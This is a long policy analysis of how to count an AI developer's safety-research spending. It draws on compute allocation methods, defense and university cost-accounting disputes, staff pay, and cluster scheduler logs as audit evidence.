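Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute capacity even if it doesn't use it. Hindustan Times lists minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Idle chips are probably not a large cost today, because Anthropic reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. They could become one if growth fell short of expectations. Amodei has said that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold.

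Suppose safety researchers use 6 percent of the available time on a $1 billion cluster, other teams use 74 percent, and 20 percent goes unused. If the developer charges each team only for the time it uses, safety's share is $60 million, or 6 percent. If it also divides the cost of the idle time among the teams in proportion to their use, safety's share rises to $75 million, or 7.5 percent.

It seems better to include idle time in the base but not in qualifying spending. Spreading its cost is a respectable accounting method, since somebody has to pay for the idle chips, but in a safety-spending ratio it gives credit for research that nobody did. Excluding idle time from qualifying spending is somewhat hard on a developer that simply ordered too many chips. Counting it would be worse, because the developer could reserve the idle 20 percent for its safety team and report 26 percent.

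Counting only compute that is actually used would not stop a developer from filling spare chips with pointless experiments. When the chips would otherwise sit unused, this costs little more than the electricity. An auditor would have to ask what the experiments were for and whether anyone read the results.

Chips can also sit idle because of a safety decision, such as Anthropic's delay of more than a month in training a new model, which The Indian Express reports. In a shared pool, the chips meant for that run could do other work, and their cost should be charged to the work they actually do.

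### Failed runs

Researchers often stop training runs that go wrong, and hardware faults can force them to repeat part of a run. A failed safety experiment should count in full, for the same reason that failed research can earn a tax credit. If a combined run fails, the developer should divide its cost as it would have if the run had succeeded.

The main risk is that a developer changes a run's stated purpose after the run fails. Suppose a $250 million capability run becomes unstable and produces a useless model, and the safety team then spends $5 million studying why. The developer might describe the whole $255 million as research into unpredictable behaviour, which would add 4.3 percentage points to safety's share of the $5.93 billion base. Only the $5 million should count, and the purpose the developer recorded before the run should stand whatever the result.

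### The price of a chip-hour

An hour on one chip can cost much more than an hour on an identical chip. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that short-term purchases turned Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. According to Asianet Newsable, the short-term capacity cost significantly more than Anthropic's multi-year commitments.

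A developer could exploit the difference by choosing which contract to charge to safety. Suppose half of a $10 billion quarterly bill pays for short-term capacity, and that short-term capacity costs exactly twice as much per hour (an invented premium). The short-term half then buys only a third of the hours. If safety researchers use 6 percent of all hours, the developer could report any of these figures:

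- $450 million, or 4.5 percent, if it assigns them only long-term capacity;
- $600 million, or 6 percent, if it charges everyone the same average price;
- $900 million, or 9 percent, if it assigns them only short-term capacity.

An average price would remove the temptation. It would also be fairer, because a chip shortage usually results from everyone's combined demand. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, so it would be odd to charge the extra cost to whichever team happened to run its experiments on those chips.

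Averaging works less well when the chips differ. A developer might have 50,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones that cost twice as much per hour and perform four times as many operations. A safety team using 10,000 of the old chips would account for 10 percent of the chip-hours, 6.7 percent of the cost and only 4 percent of the computing power. A law that counted chip-hours would encourage developers to give their safety researchers the oldest chips.

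Money is a better measure in this example, but in other cases it can understate safety work. Once a company has written off the purchase price of its own chips, they may cost little more than their electricity and upkeep, so a safety team doing useful work on them would add almost nothing to the ratio. Counting operations comes closest to measuring what researchers can do, although some experiments depend more on a chip's memory than on its speed. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but doesn't publish the share of each, so outsiders cannot convert its spending into operations. An auditor with the company's records could make the conversion and report both measures.

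Long leases raise the question of when to count the spending. Hindustan Times reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for compute and infrastructure. The company records its compute expenses as the capacity becomes available, and spending should be counted the same way under a ratio. A developer that leases a dedicated safety cluster for five years at $100 million a year should count $100 million in the first full year, not $500 million when it signs.

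Interest also needs a consistent rule. Anthropic's leases with the chipmaker Broadcom involve about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest. If a developer could count interest in the cost of its safety cluster but leave interest out of the base, its ratio would rise without any additional safety work.

### Prices between connected companies

Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its investors. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion, and that both sell it computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, which was both an investor in OpenAI and its largest compute supplier.

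An investor might accept a lower price for compute in return for a more valuable stake, so these contracts may not reflect what an unrelated buyer would pay. This is only a modest problem for the ratio if the price affects all of a developer's compute equally, because qualifying spending and a base made up only of compute then change by the same proportion. It would matter more if the base also included salaries, because discounted compute would then make up a smaller share of the total.

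The opportunity for manipulation is greater when a developer belongs to the same corporate group as its supplier, as Google's AI laboratory does. The group can set whatever internal price it likes, and can set a different one for each cluster. Suppose safety researchers use 6 of 100 identical units of compute. If the group charges 50 percent more for the safety cluster, perhaps because of its tighter security, the ratio becomes

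$$\frac{6\times 1.5}{94+6\times 1.5}=8.7\%$$

The group as a whole has spent nothing extra, apart from whatever the security really costs.

The price a company charges outsiders for compute can be used to check the price it charges internally. SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, also rents chips to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that the price is $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters through May 2029. An auditor could compare this with the price SpaceX charges its own researchers, after allowing for differences in the terms, such as Anthropic's right to cancel on 90 days' notice.

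Few groups will have such a convenient comparison. A simpler rule would ignore internal prices and use a group's actual costs for chips, buildings, power and upkeep, with no profit margin. Auditors would have to trace those costs through several companies, but they would not need to decide on a fair market price.

### Which method is hardest to manipulate?

Every method except counting the whole run relies on the cost of a run that never took place. For the combined post-training run, write $c_S$ for the cost of safety training alone, $c_C$ for capability training alone and $c_{SC}$ for both together. Safety's share is then

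$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Incremental cost} &= c_{SC}-c_C\\
\text{Stand-alone cost} &= c_S\\
\text{Shapley value} &= \tfrac12\left(c_S+c_{SC}-c_C\right)
\end{aligned}$$

A developer that exaggerates the cost of a separate safety run by $100 million gains $100 million of credit under the stand-alone method, $50 million under the Shapley value and nothing under the incremental method. If it instead understates the cost of a separate capability run by $100 million, it gains $100 million under the incremental method, $50 million under the Shapley value and nothing under the stand-alone method. The Shapley value therefore halves the largest gain from each false estimate, but it lets the developer gain from distorting either estimate or both.

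An auditor has a better chance of checking the estimated cost of the capability run than that of a separate safety run. The developer probably planned a capability run before anyone added safety to it, and may have budgets, chip requests and records from its previous model that show what that run would have cost. Engineers can also repeat a small version of the run without the safety training and measure the difference. The estimate for the safety run is usually speculation, because a company with no commercial use for a model might never have considered training it.

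Another weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on how many purposes are listed. In the combined run, the $200 million that serves both purposes is split equally between them. If the developer counts refusing dangerous requests and admitting mistakes as two purposes, the split assigns safety two thirds of the shared cost, which raises its share of the run to $333 million and the developer's ratio to 10.7 percent. If the regulator instead divides capability into software and conversation, the split assigns safety only one third, which lowers its share to $267 million and the ratio to 9.6 percent, below the minimum. A law could fix the list of purposes in advance, but new kinds of training would soon make it out of date.

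Counting the whole run as safety spending requires no speculation, but it is by far the easiest method to abuse. A developer could add a little safety training to its most expensive commercial run and claim the run's entire cost. A law could require safety to be the run's dominant purpose, but a developer might then describe its largest run that way.

| Method | What an auditor has to establish | Easiest way to inflate safety's share |
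|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | What the run would have cost without safety | Plan an unrealistically small capability run |
| Shapley value | The cost of each purpose alone and in every combination | List safety as several purposes |
| Stand-alone cost | What a separate safety run would have cost | Assume an extravagant separate run |
| Whole run | The total cost of the run | Add a little safety work to a large run |

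Incremental cost is the best default because its estimate is the easiest to check and it gives no credit for work the developer would have done anyway. Its main disadvantage is that it can penalise efficient engineering. If the developer found a way to add the same safety training for $50 million, its ratio would fall from 8.4 to 5.9 percent. The developer might even prefer two separate runs, which would cost an extra $200 million in total but raise the ratio to 11.4 percent. Spending that $200 million on new safety research would raise the ratio by the same amount and do more good, but a separate run might be easier to organise and to prove.

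Legislators can allow for the strictness of incremental cost by setting a lower minimum. They could also require developers to report both the incremental and the stand-alone cost of each large shared run. A developer whose incremental figure is above the minimum has complied, however the remaining shared cost is divided. If even the stand-alone figure is below the minimum, the developer has failed under any division in the core. Auditors could then concentrate on developers for which the minimum lies between the two figures, such as the one in this example with 8.4 and 11.8 percent.

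## How can the cost of staff and overheads be divided?

American government contractors have worked under detailed rules on dividing staff costs and overheads since the 1970s. A shipyard that builds warships for the Navy at cost and oil tankers for private customers at a fixed price has a reason to charge tanker expenses to the warships. The Cost Accounting Standards, which make up *Part 9904* of the federal acquisition rules, limit how far it can do so. An AI developer close to a minimum safety ratio would have a similar reason to record capability research expenses as safety spending.

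### Direct costs, pools and measures

A direct cost is one that a contractor can identify with a single contract, such as the wages of a welder who works on one ship. An indirect cost, such as heating the shipyard, serves several contracts at once. The contractor collects indirect costs in pools and spreads each pool in proportion to some measure of activity, such as labour hours. If an AI developer had a pool of O dollars, and safety accounted for $x_s$ of the x units of activity, safety's part of the pool would be

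$$O_s = O\,\frac{x_s}{x}$$

Standard 402 requires a contractor to treat costs with the same purpose, in similar circumstances, either always as direct or always as indirect. In one of its examples, a plant has ten firefighters for general protection, whose pay is an indirect cost, and a new contract requires three more to guard flammable materials around the clock. The contractor may charge that contract directly for the three, and also allocate to it a share of the other ten's pay, only if its disclosed accounting practices treat the two groups as serving different purposes.

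An AI developer that mixes two methods of dividing recruitment costs can count some of the cost twice. Suppose it spends $50 million on recruitment, including $10 million on recruiters who hire only safety researchers, and safety has 10 percent of the staff. If the developer pooled all its recruiters and divided the cost by headcount, safety's share would be $5 million. If it charged every recruiter to the team that needed the staff, safety's share would be $10 million. Either method is defensible. But if it charged the $10 million directly to safety and then added 10 percent of the other $40 million, safety's share would be $14 million, even though the other $40 million paid for hiring everyone else.

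Under Standard 418, the costs in a pool should have a similar relationship to the work they support, so a factory whose machining and assembly costs follow different patterns needs a separate pool for each. The best measure for dividing a pool is the resources each project uses. If the contractor cannot practically measure those, it should use the output each project receives or, failing that, a substitute that varies with the service provided. If a pool contains a lot of management cost, the contractor instead divides it in proportion to the activity being managed, usually measured by labour hours or labour cost, or by machine hours if the pool consists mostly of facility costs.

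Standard 420 applies to independent research, which a contractor undertakes without a grant or contract requiring it. The contractor must record costs by project, although it can combine small projects. It charges each project for direct costs and related overheads, but not for the general cost of running the business. It normally cannot move research costs from one year to another, which would be a useful rule for a ratio measured annually.

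### Time records and floor checks

These calculations depend on knowing what people worked on. In one example in *Part 9904*, engineers record their hours against job numbers, and the company uses the records to charge their pay to contracts. The records can be false. In 2017 the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls agreed to settle claims that it had knowingly overbilled for labour on Navy and Coast Guard ships, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $9.2 Million to Settle False Billing Allegations*.

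The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits military contractors, tests time records with workplace visits known as floor checks. The visits are unannounced, so a company cannot easily rehearse its staff. Auditors ask employees what they are working on and compare the answers with their time records and job instructions.

Floor checks would work reasonably well at an AI developer, where an auditor could also look at the experiment on a researcher's screen. They would catch an engineer who charged her time to safety while building a shopping assistant. They would be less useful for dual-use work, because a researcher may sincerely describe a project as safety research when a colleague would call it capability research.

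### Newport News Shipbuilding

Newport News Shipbuilding earned 85 to 99 percent of its yearly revenue from the Navy in the 1990s, mostly under contracts whose price depended on its costs. It wanted to return to commercial shipbuilding with an oil tanker called the Double Eagle, and it charged most of the design work to independent research. This made that work an indirect cost, which the Navy reimbursed in proportion to its share of the company's contracts (Department of Defense, *Northrop Grumman Agrees to Pay the U.S. Government $60 Million*, 2003).

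Under federal rules, independent research excludes effort "required in the performance of a contract". In October 1994 Newport News Shipbuilding signed contracts for four tankers with affiliates of Eletson, a Greek shipping company, and a year later it sold five more to Van Ommeren Shipping. The contracts required it to "design, construct, equip and complete" each ship, according to the trial judge in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc.* (Ellis, 2003). The company kept charging design work to independent research. It argued that it was developing a general "class design" for many possible customers, and that only changes for a particular buyer belonged to that buyer's contract.

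The company accordingly cut its engineering budget for the first Eletson ship from an early estimate of 120,000 hours to 10,000 by May 1995. The government counted about 1.64 million hours charged to research and 217,000 to the tanker contracts, while the company's expert counted 1.76 million and 220,000. The two sides nearly agreed on the hours but disagreed about whether tens of millions of dollars belonged in the research account, so better timesheets would not have settled the dispute.

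The company knew that its reading could be challenged. In March 1995 its vice president of contracts described a restrictive and a liberal interpretation of the rule, and concluded that the company could choose any reasonable one. Its outside adviser, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, considered the approach "theoretically appropriate". But the firm also warned in its notes that the word "design" in the Eletson contract supported the government's position, and suggested that the company consider disclosing its method.

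The government alleged that the company had mischarged the Navy more than $72 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against Newport News Shipbuilding* (2003). Ellis ruled in July 2003 that the exclusion covered any work the company needed to do to fulfil a contract, even if the contract didn't mention the work and other ships would benefit from it. He left for trial how much of the disputed spending was improper and whether the company had knowingly made false claims. A month later Northrop Grumman, which had owned the shipyard since 2001, agreed to pay $60 million. It denied liability and said it had settled so that its managers could concentrate on the business, according to Government Executive's *Northrop Grumman settles overbilling claim for $60 million* (2003).

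Seven years later, a federal appeals court read the same phrase the other way. ATK Thiokol had upgraded a rocket motor that it hoped to sell to several customers. Mitsubishi agreed to buy the upgraded motor but refused to pay for the general development work, so ATK charged that work to independent research. Ellis's interpretation would have excluded the work because ATK could not have fulfilled the contract without it. Bryson (2010), in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*, found the wording ambiguous and its history inconclusive. He held for the court that the exclusion covered only work that a contract specifically requires, partly because under a broader reading the first customer could be charged for developing a whole product line.

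By then, officials and contractors had been arguing about the phrase since 1971. An AI law could easily create a similar dispute. Suppose a developer promises a bank that its chatbot will not reveal account details, then spends $20 million training all its models to resist attempts to extract private information. If the law excluded work "required in the performance of a contract", Ellis's reading would exclude the $20 million, while Bryson's would let the developer count it unless the contract specifically required the training. Legislators could prevent much of this dispute by choosing one reading and including worked examples in the law.

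Prior disclosure would also help. The Defense Department had repeatedly reviewed and accepted ATK's consistent accounting practice before the dispute. Newport News had documents that gave some indication of its method, but Ellis found that they did not conclusively show that it had told the government. A safety law could require each developer to file its method before the year begins, so that a regulator could object before any money was at stake.

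### Stanford's research overheads

Universities add a percentage to the direct cost of federally funded research to pay for buildings, libraries and administration. GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, told legislators that Stanford's rate rose from 58 percent in 1980 to 74 percent in 1990. At 74 percent, the government paid $1.74 million for a project with $1 million in direct costs. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Stanford wanted 78 percent for 1991, but that federal auditors thought only 61 percent was justified.

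Paul Biddle, who oversaw research contracts at Stanford for the Office of Naval Research, alleged in September 1990 that the university had overcharged taxpayers by as much as $200 million during the 1980s. After a six-month investigation, the office's inspector general found some validity in Biddle's concerns but called the calculations speculative, and could not produce a reliable figure himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Says Stanford Overbilled U.S. but Rejects $200-Million Estimate*.

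The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Investigated on New Overbilling Charges* explains how Biddle later raised his estimate to $480 million. Stanford had asked for a 29 percent rate for employee benefits in 1991–92, and auditors had suggested 19 percent. Biddle applied that difference to the whole of the 1980s, which added $180 million. He added another $100 million because the government's inventory of research equipment did not match Stanford's, although the mismatch may simply reflect bad record-keeping.

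| When | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | $200 million | Biddle's first estimate of overcharging in the 1980s |
| March 1991 | $3.6 million | Unallowable or inappropriate charges reported by GAO, of which almost $1 million had reached the government in error |
| 1991 | $480 million | Biddle's revised estimate |
| October 1994 | $1.2 million | Stanford's final payment for 1981 to 1992 |

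Stanford's final payment was a quarter of 1 percent of the largest amount alleged. The university's press office, the Stanford News Service (1994), reported that the government stated it had no claim against Stanford for fraud or misrepresentation. Before the settlement, Stanford had withdrawn or repaid charges for items such as flowers and depreciation on a yacht. These charges attracted most of the publicity, but they were tiny compared with the sums that depended on how the university divided its ordinary running costs.

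Stanford's overheads may have been wrong by more than the $1.2 million in the settlement. Stanford and the Navy office had signed agreements on how to divide the costs of utilities, libraries and administration. GAO thought several of these agreements rested on questionable assumptions, but the settlement accepted them as valid, so the government could not recover money just because the terms were generous. Stanford also gave up its own claims, which an earlier Stanford News Service announcement had put at more than $60 million. The government had already cut Stanford's overhead rate from 70 to 55.5 percent, which cost the university about $20 million in a year.

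Stanford spent over $25 million on outside accountants and consultants to resolve the dispute, about twenty times its final payment, and at one point 30 government auditors were examining its books. The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Assailed Over Bid to Bill U.S. for Study* reported that the university also planned new studies of how to allocate its overheads, which would cost an estimated $3 million to $5 million for the first round and $2 million a year to update. A frontier developer could easily afford such studies. A regulator that approves a developer's allocation method should give the approval an expiry date, so that a mistake does not bind the regulator for a decade.

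### Researchers, managers and shared engineers

An AI developer could divide a researcher's pay by her hours. If she earns $500,000 and spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on safety, 60 percent of her pay, or $300,000, counts. But salaried researchers often work longer than their contracts require. If she also spends 20 unrecorded hours a week on a product launch, safety takes up only 24 of her 60 hours, so only 40 percent of her pay, or $200,000, should count. A law should therefore require staff to record all their hours, including unpaid overtime. The records need not be very precise, since few researchers could say to the nearest ten minutes how long they spent on each project.

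A manager's time is harder to divide, because a meeting about hiring or budgets may serve every team. Under Standard 418, the developer would divide her pay according to the work of the people she manages. If she earns $1.2 million and supervises 10 safety researchers and 30 capability researchers who work similar hours, $300,000 of her pay counts as safety spending. If the safety researchers are more senior and receive 40 percent of the two teams' pay, dividing her pay in the same proportion raises that amount to $480,000. Where one project benefits much more or less than the usual allocation reflects, Standard 418 lets the contractor and the government agree on a special allocation. This might be appropriate for a manager who spends most of a year on one launch.

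A developer can divide the cost of the engineers who run a shared cluster in several ways. Suppose the team costs $30 million a year. Safety's share would be $2.4 million by the engineers' recorded hours (8 percent of which go to safety researchers), $4.5 million by requests answered (15 percent) and $0.9 million by chip-hours (3 percent). Recorded hours are the best choice under Standard 418 because they measure how much of the engineers' time safety researchers use, whereas a count of requests would give a forgotten password the same weight as a week-long repair.

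### Pay in shares

AI companies pay many researchers largely in shares, whose price can rise or fall several-fold in a few years. In their accounts, companies normally value a share award as of the day they grant it, then spread that value over the period the employee must stay to earn it. The recorded costs of two people doing the same job can therefore be very different if they joined at different times.

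Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and 900 other researchers. Each receives a salary of $300,000 and 10,000 shares a year. The 900 received their awards when a share was worth $20, so each costs $500,000 a year. The company hired the safety team later, at $70 a share, so each of its members costs $1 million. Safety's share of research pay is

$$\frac{100\times 1}{100\times 1+900\times 0.5}=18.2\%$$

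although the team has only 10 percent of the researchers.

Valuing everyone's shares at the current price would bring the figure back to 10 percent, but the overall ratio would then depend on the share price. At $70 a share, all 1,000 researchers would cost $1 billion. If the developer also spent $5 billion on compute, including $150 million for safety, its ratio would be 4.2 percent. If the share price then doubled, the ratio would rise to 4.8 percent without any change in the work, because safety accounts for a larger part of this company's staff than of its compute.

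An average rate for each grade of employee would avoid both problems. *Part 9904* already lets contractors charge an average labour rate when employees are interchangeable, provided they correct any material difference from actual cost at least once a year. In the share example, an average based on the original awards would put every researcher at $550,000 and safety's share at 10 percent. But an average hides differences in ability, so a developer could staff its safety team with the least capable people in each grade and still receive full credit for them.

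### How the choice of overhead measure changes the ratio

The invented developer spent $2 billion on research staff and $8 billion on research compute. Safety took 15 percent of the staff cost and 3 percent of the compute, which gave a safety ratio of 5.4 percent. Now suppose the developer also has $1 billion of shared overheads, and that 200 of its 2,000 staff work on safety and earn more than the average employee. The base becomes $11 billion, and the legal minimum is 6 percent.

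| Measure used to spread the overheads | Safety's share of the measure | Overheads assigned to safety | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10% | $100m | 5.8% |
| Pay | 15% | $150m | 6.3% |
| Compute | 3% | $30m | 5.2% |
| Headcount for one pool, compute for another | 10% and 3% | $72m | 5.6% |

The developer complies only if it allocates overheads in proportion to pay, but better-paid people do not obviously use more office space or make more work for the recruitment department. The method in the last row follows Standard 418 most closely. It assumes that $600 million of the overheads depends on the number of people and that $400 million is spent on running the clusters, so it allocates the first amount by headcount and the second by compute.

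A fixed percentage would be simpler. CSPO's *The Indirect Costs of Knowledge* recounts that many federal agencies began reimbursing universities' overheads shortly after the Second World War at a flat 8 or 15 percent of direct costs. But if an AI law added the same percentage p to both safety spending and the base, it would cancel out:

$$\frac{Q(1+p)}{B(1+p)}=\frac{Q}{B}$$

The developer's ratio would still be 5.4 percent. A law could reach the same result by leaving general overheads out of both totals, which would avoid arguments about how to divide them. The developer could still count costs that clearly belong to one team, such as guards for a cluster used only by safety researchers, as long as it assigned the cost of other teams' guards to those teams.

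If legislators did want to include overheads, they could limit how much counts as safety spending. After the Stanford dispute, the federal government capped its payments for universities' administrative costs at 26 percent. The cap affected 69 to 82 of the 140 universities surveyed, according to GAO's *University Research* (1995). A cap like this limits how much a generous allocation can inflate the safety total, but it doesn't show what the overheads really were.

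### When AI agents do the research

Dividing costs by time records or headcount assumes that people do most of the work. Anthropic says Claude already writes most of the company's new code. As AI agents take over research tasks too, part of the cost of research moves from payroll to compute.

A staff-based ratio leaves out the compute used to run research agents. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each, and 100 of them work on safety. The capability teams also use $2 billion of compute to run research agents, while the safety team uses $50 million. Safety then accounts for 10% of spending on researchers' pay, but only about 5% once this compute is included.

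| | Safety | All research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | $100m | $1,000m | 10% |
| Compute for research agents | $50m | $2,050m | 2.4% |
| Both together | $150m | $3,050m | 4.9% |

The staff ratio would remain at 10 percent however many more agents the capability teams ran.

Researchers' time records would become less informative too. A researcher could supervise fifty agents improving a training method and five looking for signs of deception, and read reports from both groups in the same hour. Standard 418 has a rule for services that benefit several projects at once. In its example, the managers of two contracts travel on the same company flight, and the company divides the cost between the contracts. The developer could divide the researcher's hour similarly, perhaps by the compute each group of agents used. The division of her pay would then add little information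 to the compute figures.

Some developers might propose converting agents' work into equivalent staff time. A task that costs $2,000 in compute might have taken an engineer a month and cost about $40,000, so the conversion would multiply the reported spending by twenty. The larger figure would depend on a guess about how long a person would have taken, and on the assumption that the company would have paid someone to do the task at all. It would be safer to count agents as compute, at what they cost to run. It would still be hard to tell safety agents from capability agents, but an auditor could start from a real expense.

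A minimum based on staff could discourage developers from automating safety research. If the safety team above used agents to do the work of 60 of its 100 researchers, and those 60 left the company, safety's share of the remaining staff would fall from 10 percent to 4.3 percent. The remaining 40 researchers might produce more than the original team did, but the developer would breach a 10 percent minimum until it hired more safety staff or cut its capability staff.

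## What can compute logs prove?

As AI agents take over more research, auditors of a safety-spending ratio will rely less on timesheets and more on records from the computers that run the agents. Every large cluster has a scheduler, a program that queues jobs, assigns chips to them and logs the jobs it starts. The log is good evidence of how much compute a job used, when it ran and whose budget was charged, but poor evidence of what the job was for.

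### What a cluster records

Slurm is a free scheduler for computing clusters. SchedMD's *sacct* manual page lists more than 100 fields that Slurm's accounting command can report for a job. An auditor would mainly need the fields in this invented record.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Job number | 730214 |
| User | A researcher's login name |
| Account | Alignment team |
| Resources | 2,000 chips |
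| Start | 3 March, 09:00 |
| End | 8 March, 09:00 |
| Final state | Completed |
| Project tag | "honesty-training" |

The job held 2,000 chips for 120 hours, so it used 240,000 chip-hours. Frontier developers may run other schedulers, including ones they wrote, but any scheduler has to track which job holds which chips.

An auditor can trust some fields more than others. The scheduler records the chips and times automatically, but people choose the project tag, which the manual calls an "arbitrary string", so a researcher can label any job "safety". Slurm also has commands for editing a job's comment field. Slurm can keep a copy of the script that launched a job, which would help an auditor find the code, but only if an administrator has enabled that option. A safety law could require developers to enable it.

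Some of the largest jobs are services that run continuously, such as a model answering requests from customers and employees. A service that holds 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, and the scheduler may log all of it as a single job. If the safety team sent 5 percent of the requests, its share would be about 360,000 chip-hours, assuming its requests used as much compute on average as everyone else's. The auditor would need the service's own request log to work out that share.

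### From the supplier's invoice to the research result

The scheduler's log is one link in a longer trail. An auditor can compare each record with the one before it.

| Record | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | How many chips the developer bought or rented |
| Inventory of working chips | Chips that were broken, not yet installed or lent to another company |
| Scheduler log | How many of the available hours went to jobs |
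| Project tags | How many hours the developer claims as safety |
| Project register | Whether each tagged project had a stated aim before its jobs began |
| Code and results | Whether the work matched the aim |

The audit trail should start with invoices because a developer can raise its ratio by leaving a cluster out of the base. An auditor who started with the log would see only the clusters the developer chose to include. Auditors can also check the invoices against electricity bills and rental contracts.

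Export inspectors usually worry about missing chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that equipment runs, as well as reading a sample of serial numbers. An auditor of a safety-spending ratio would look for undeclared chips instead, but could use the same serial numbers to match machines to invoices.

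The project register is the developer's own list of its research projects, with an owner, aim, budget and start date for each. It is useful only if the developer writes each entry before the work begins. A scheduler could reject any job whose tag does not match an open project. This would prevent misspelled and invented tags, but a researcher could still choose the wrong project.

### Reconciling one month

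Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips available for 30 days. The total is

$$100{,}000\times 24\times 30 = 72\text{ million chip-hours}$$

The log shows that jobs used 61.2 million of these hours, including 6.12 million tagged as safety. The auditor has to account for the remaining 10.8 million hours.

| Use | Chip-hours | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs tagged safety | 6.12m | 8.5% |
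| All other jobs | 55.08m | 76.5% |
| Reserved for a team but unused | 2.40m | 3.3% |
| Under repair or maintenance | 3.60m | 5.0% |
| Idle | 4.80m | 6.7% |
| **Total** | **72.00m** | **100%** |

Safety work accounts for 10 percent of used chip time but 8.5 percent of available chip time. If the legal minimum were 9 percent, the developer would comply only if its share were measured against used time. Available time is the better base if the law also counts the cost of idle chips.

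Slurm's summary would give the auditor a third figure. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for Slurm's reporting command, explains that "allocated" time includes chips that a team has reserved, even when no job is running on them. In this example, allocated time would therefore be 63.6 million chip-hours, and safety's share would be 9.6 percent. A separate report on each account's usage divides idle reserved time evenly among the accounts that have access to it. If the safety team and one other team could both use the reserved chips, that report would add 1.2 million unused hours to safety's total and raise its share of allocated time to 11.5 percent. Because the share can change this much without anyone falsifying a record, a law should specify exactly which hours count.

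Slurm's default settings can also cause honest mistakes. Its job records show a job's full running time, including any part outside the period the auditor requested. If a training run on 20,000 chips began ten days before a 30-day month and ended on its last day, the record would show 19.2 million chip-hours, of which only 14.4 million belong to that month. When a job restarts under the same number, the default list shows only the latest record, so most of a long run that restarted after a hardware fault could disappear from the total. The list also covers only the local cluster by default, and the usage reports count ordinary processors rather than AI chips unless the user specifies otherwise. An auditor who knows about the relevant options can correct all of these problems.

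A missing cluster is more serious. If the developer also had 20,000 chips at another site and used none of them for safety, the available total would be 86.4 million chip-hours and safety's share would be 7.1 percent, but the first site's log would still look complete. Chips that arrive during the month require a smaller adjustment, which raises safety's share. If 10,000 of the original 100,000 chips had arrived halfway through the month, only 68.4 million chip-hours would have been available, and safety's share would have been 8.9 percent.

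The auditor can then compare the safety tags with the project register. Suppose 5.4 million of the 6.12 million tagged hours belong to registered safety projects, and the rest belong to projects with no entry or with a commercial aim. The supported share is 5.4 million out of 72 million hours, or 7.5 percent. The developer should have a chance to explain the other 720,000 hours, since some researchers will have made innocent mistakes, but those hours should not count as qualifying spending until it does.

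A year of logs reconciled this way would show whether the single week behind Anthropic's 6 percent estimate was typical, but it would not make the labels more accurate.

### How much computation is in a chip-hour?

A chip-hour measures how long a job held a chip, and some jobs leave their chips waiting for data most of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a chip's utilisation, the fraction of its maximum speed that it achieves, can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating the computation in a job as

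$$C = P\,U\,t\,N$$

where P is one chip's maximum number of operations per second, U is utilisation, t is the running time in seconds and N is the number of chips.

For example, if each of the 2,000 chips in the honesty-training job can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the job achieves 40 percent utilisation for five days, it performs about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. At 2 percent utilisation, it would perform one twentieth as many, but the scheduler would log 240,000 chip-hours in both cases. A developer could give its safety team plenty of chip-hours for work that makes little use of the chips. This need not be deliberate, because interpretability researchers often have good reasons to stop a model midway and examine it.

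A chip sometimes repeats a calculation because that is faster than fetching the earlier answer from memory. The chip can therefore perform more operations than the training method requires, and a law would have to specify whether to count all the operations performed or only those required.

If a cloud company cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a standard value or estimating it from electricity use. A standard value would be little help with a ratio, because applying the same utilisation to every job on identical chips gives the same result as counting chip-hours. Chip-hours are probably good enough for a first law, provided that developers also report average utilisation for safety jobs and for all jobs. The auditor could then ask about any large gap between the two averages.

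### Telling training from inference

Outsiders have been looking for ways to check what AI chips are doing since at least 2023. Gan traces the idea to three works. Shavit (2023) argued that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that outsiders can detect and count compute, and Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud companies can tell whether a job is training or inference.

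These researchers mostly had laws with training-compute thresholds in mind. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds, such as those in the EU's AI Act, count the compute that a developer uses to train a model. To enforce such a threshold, a regulator needs to know whether a large training run took place, but to enforce a safety-spending ratio, it needs to know what all of the developer's jobs were for.

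Researchers have since made progress on the simpler question of whether a chip is training a model or doing something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that classifies a chip's work this way using nine measurements taken once a second, including power use, temperature and memory use. The program does not need access to the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on nine types of Nvidia chip with 162 workloads, such as training language models, answering questions, rendering video and mining cryptocurrency.

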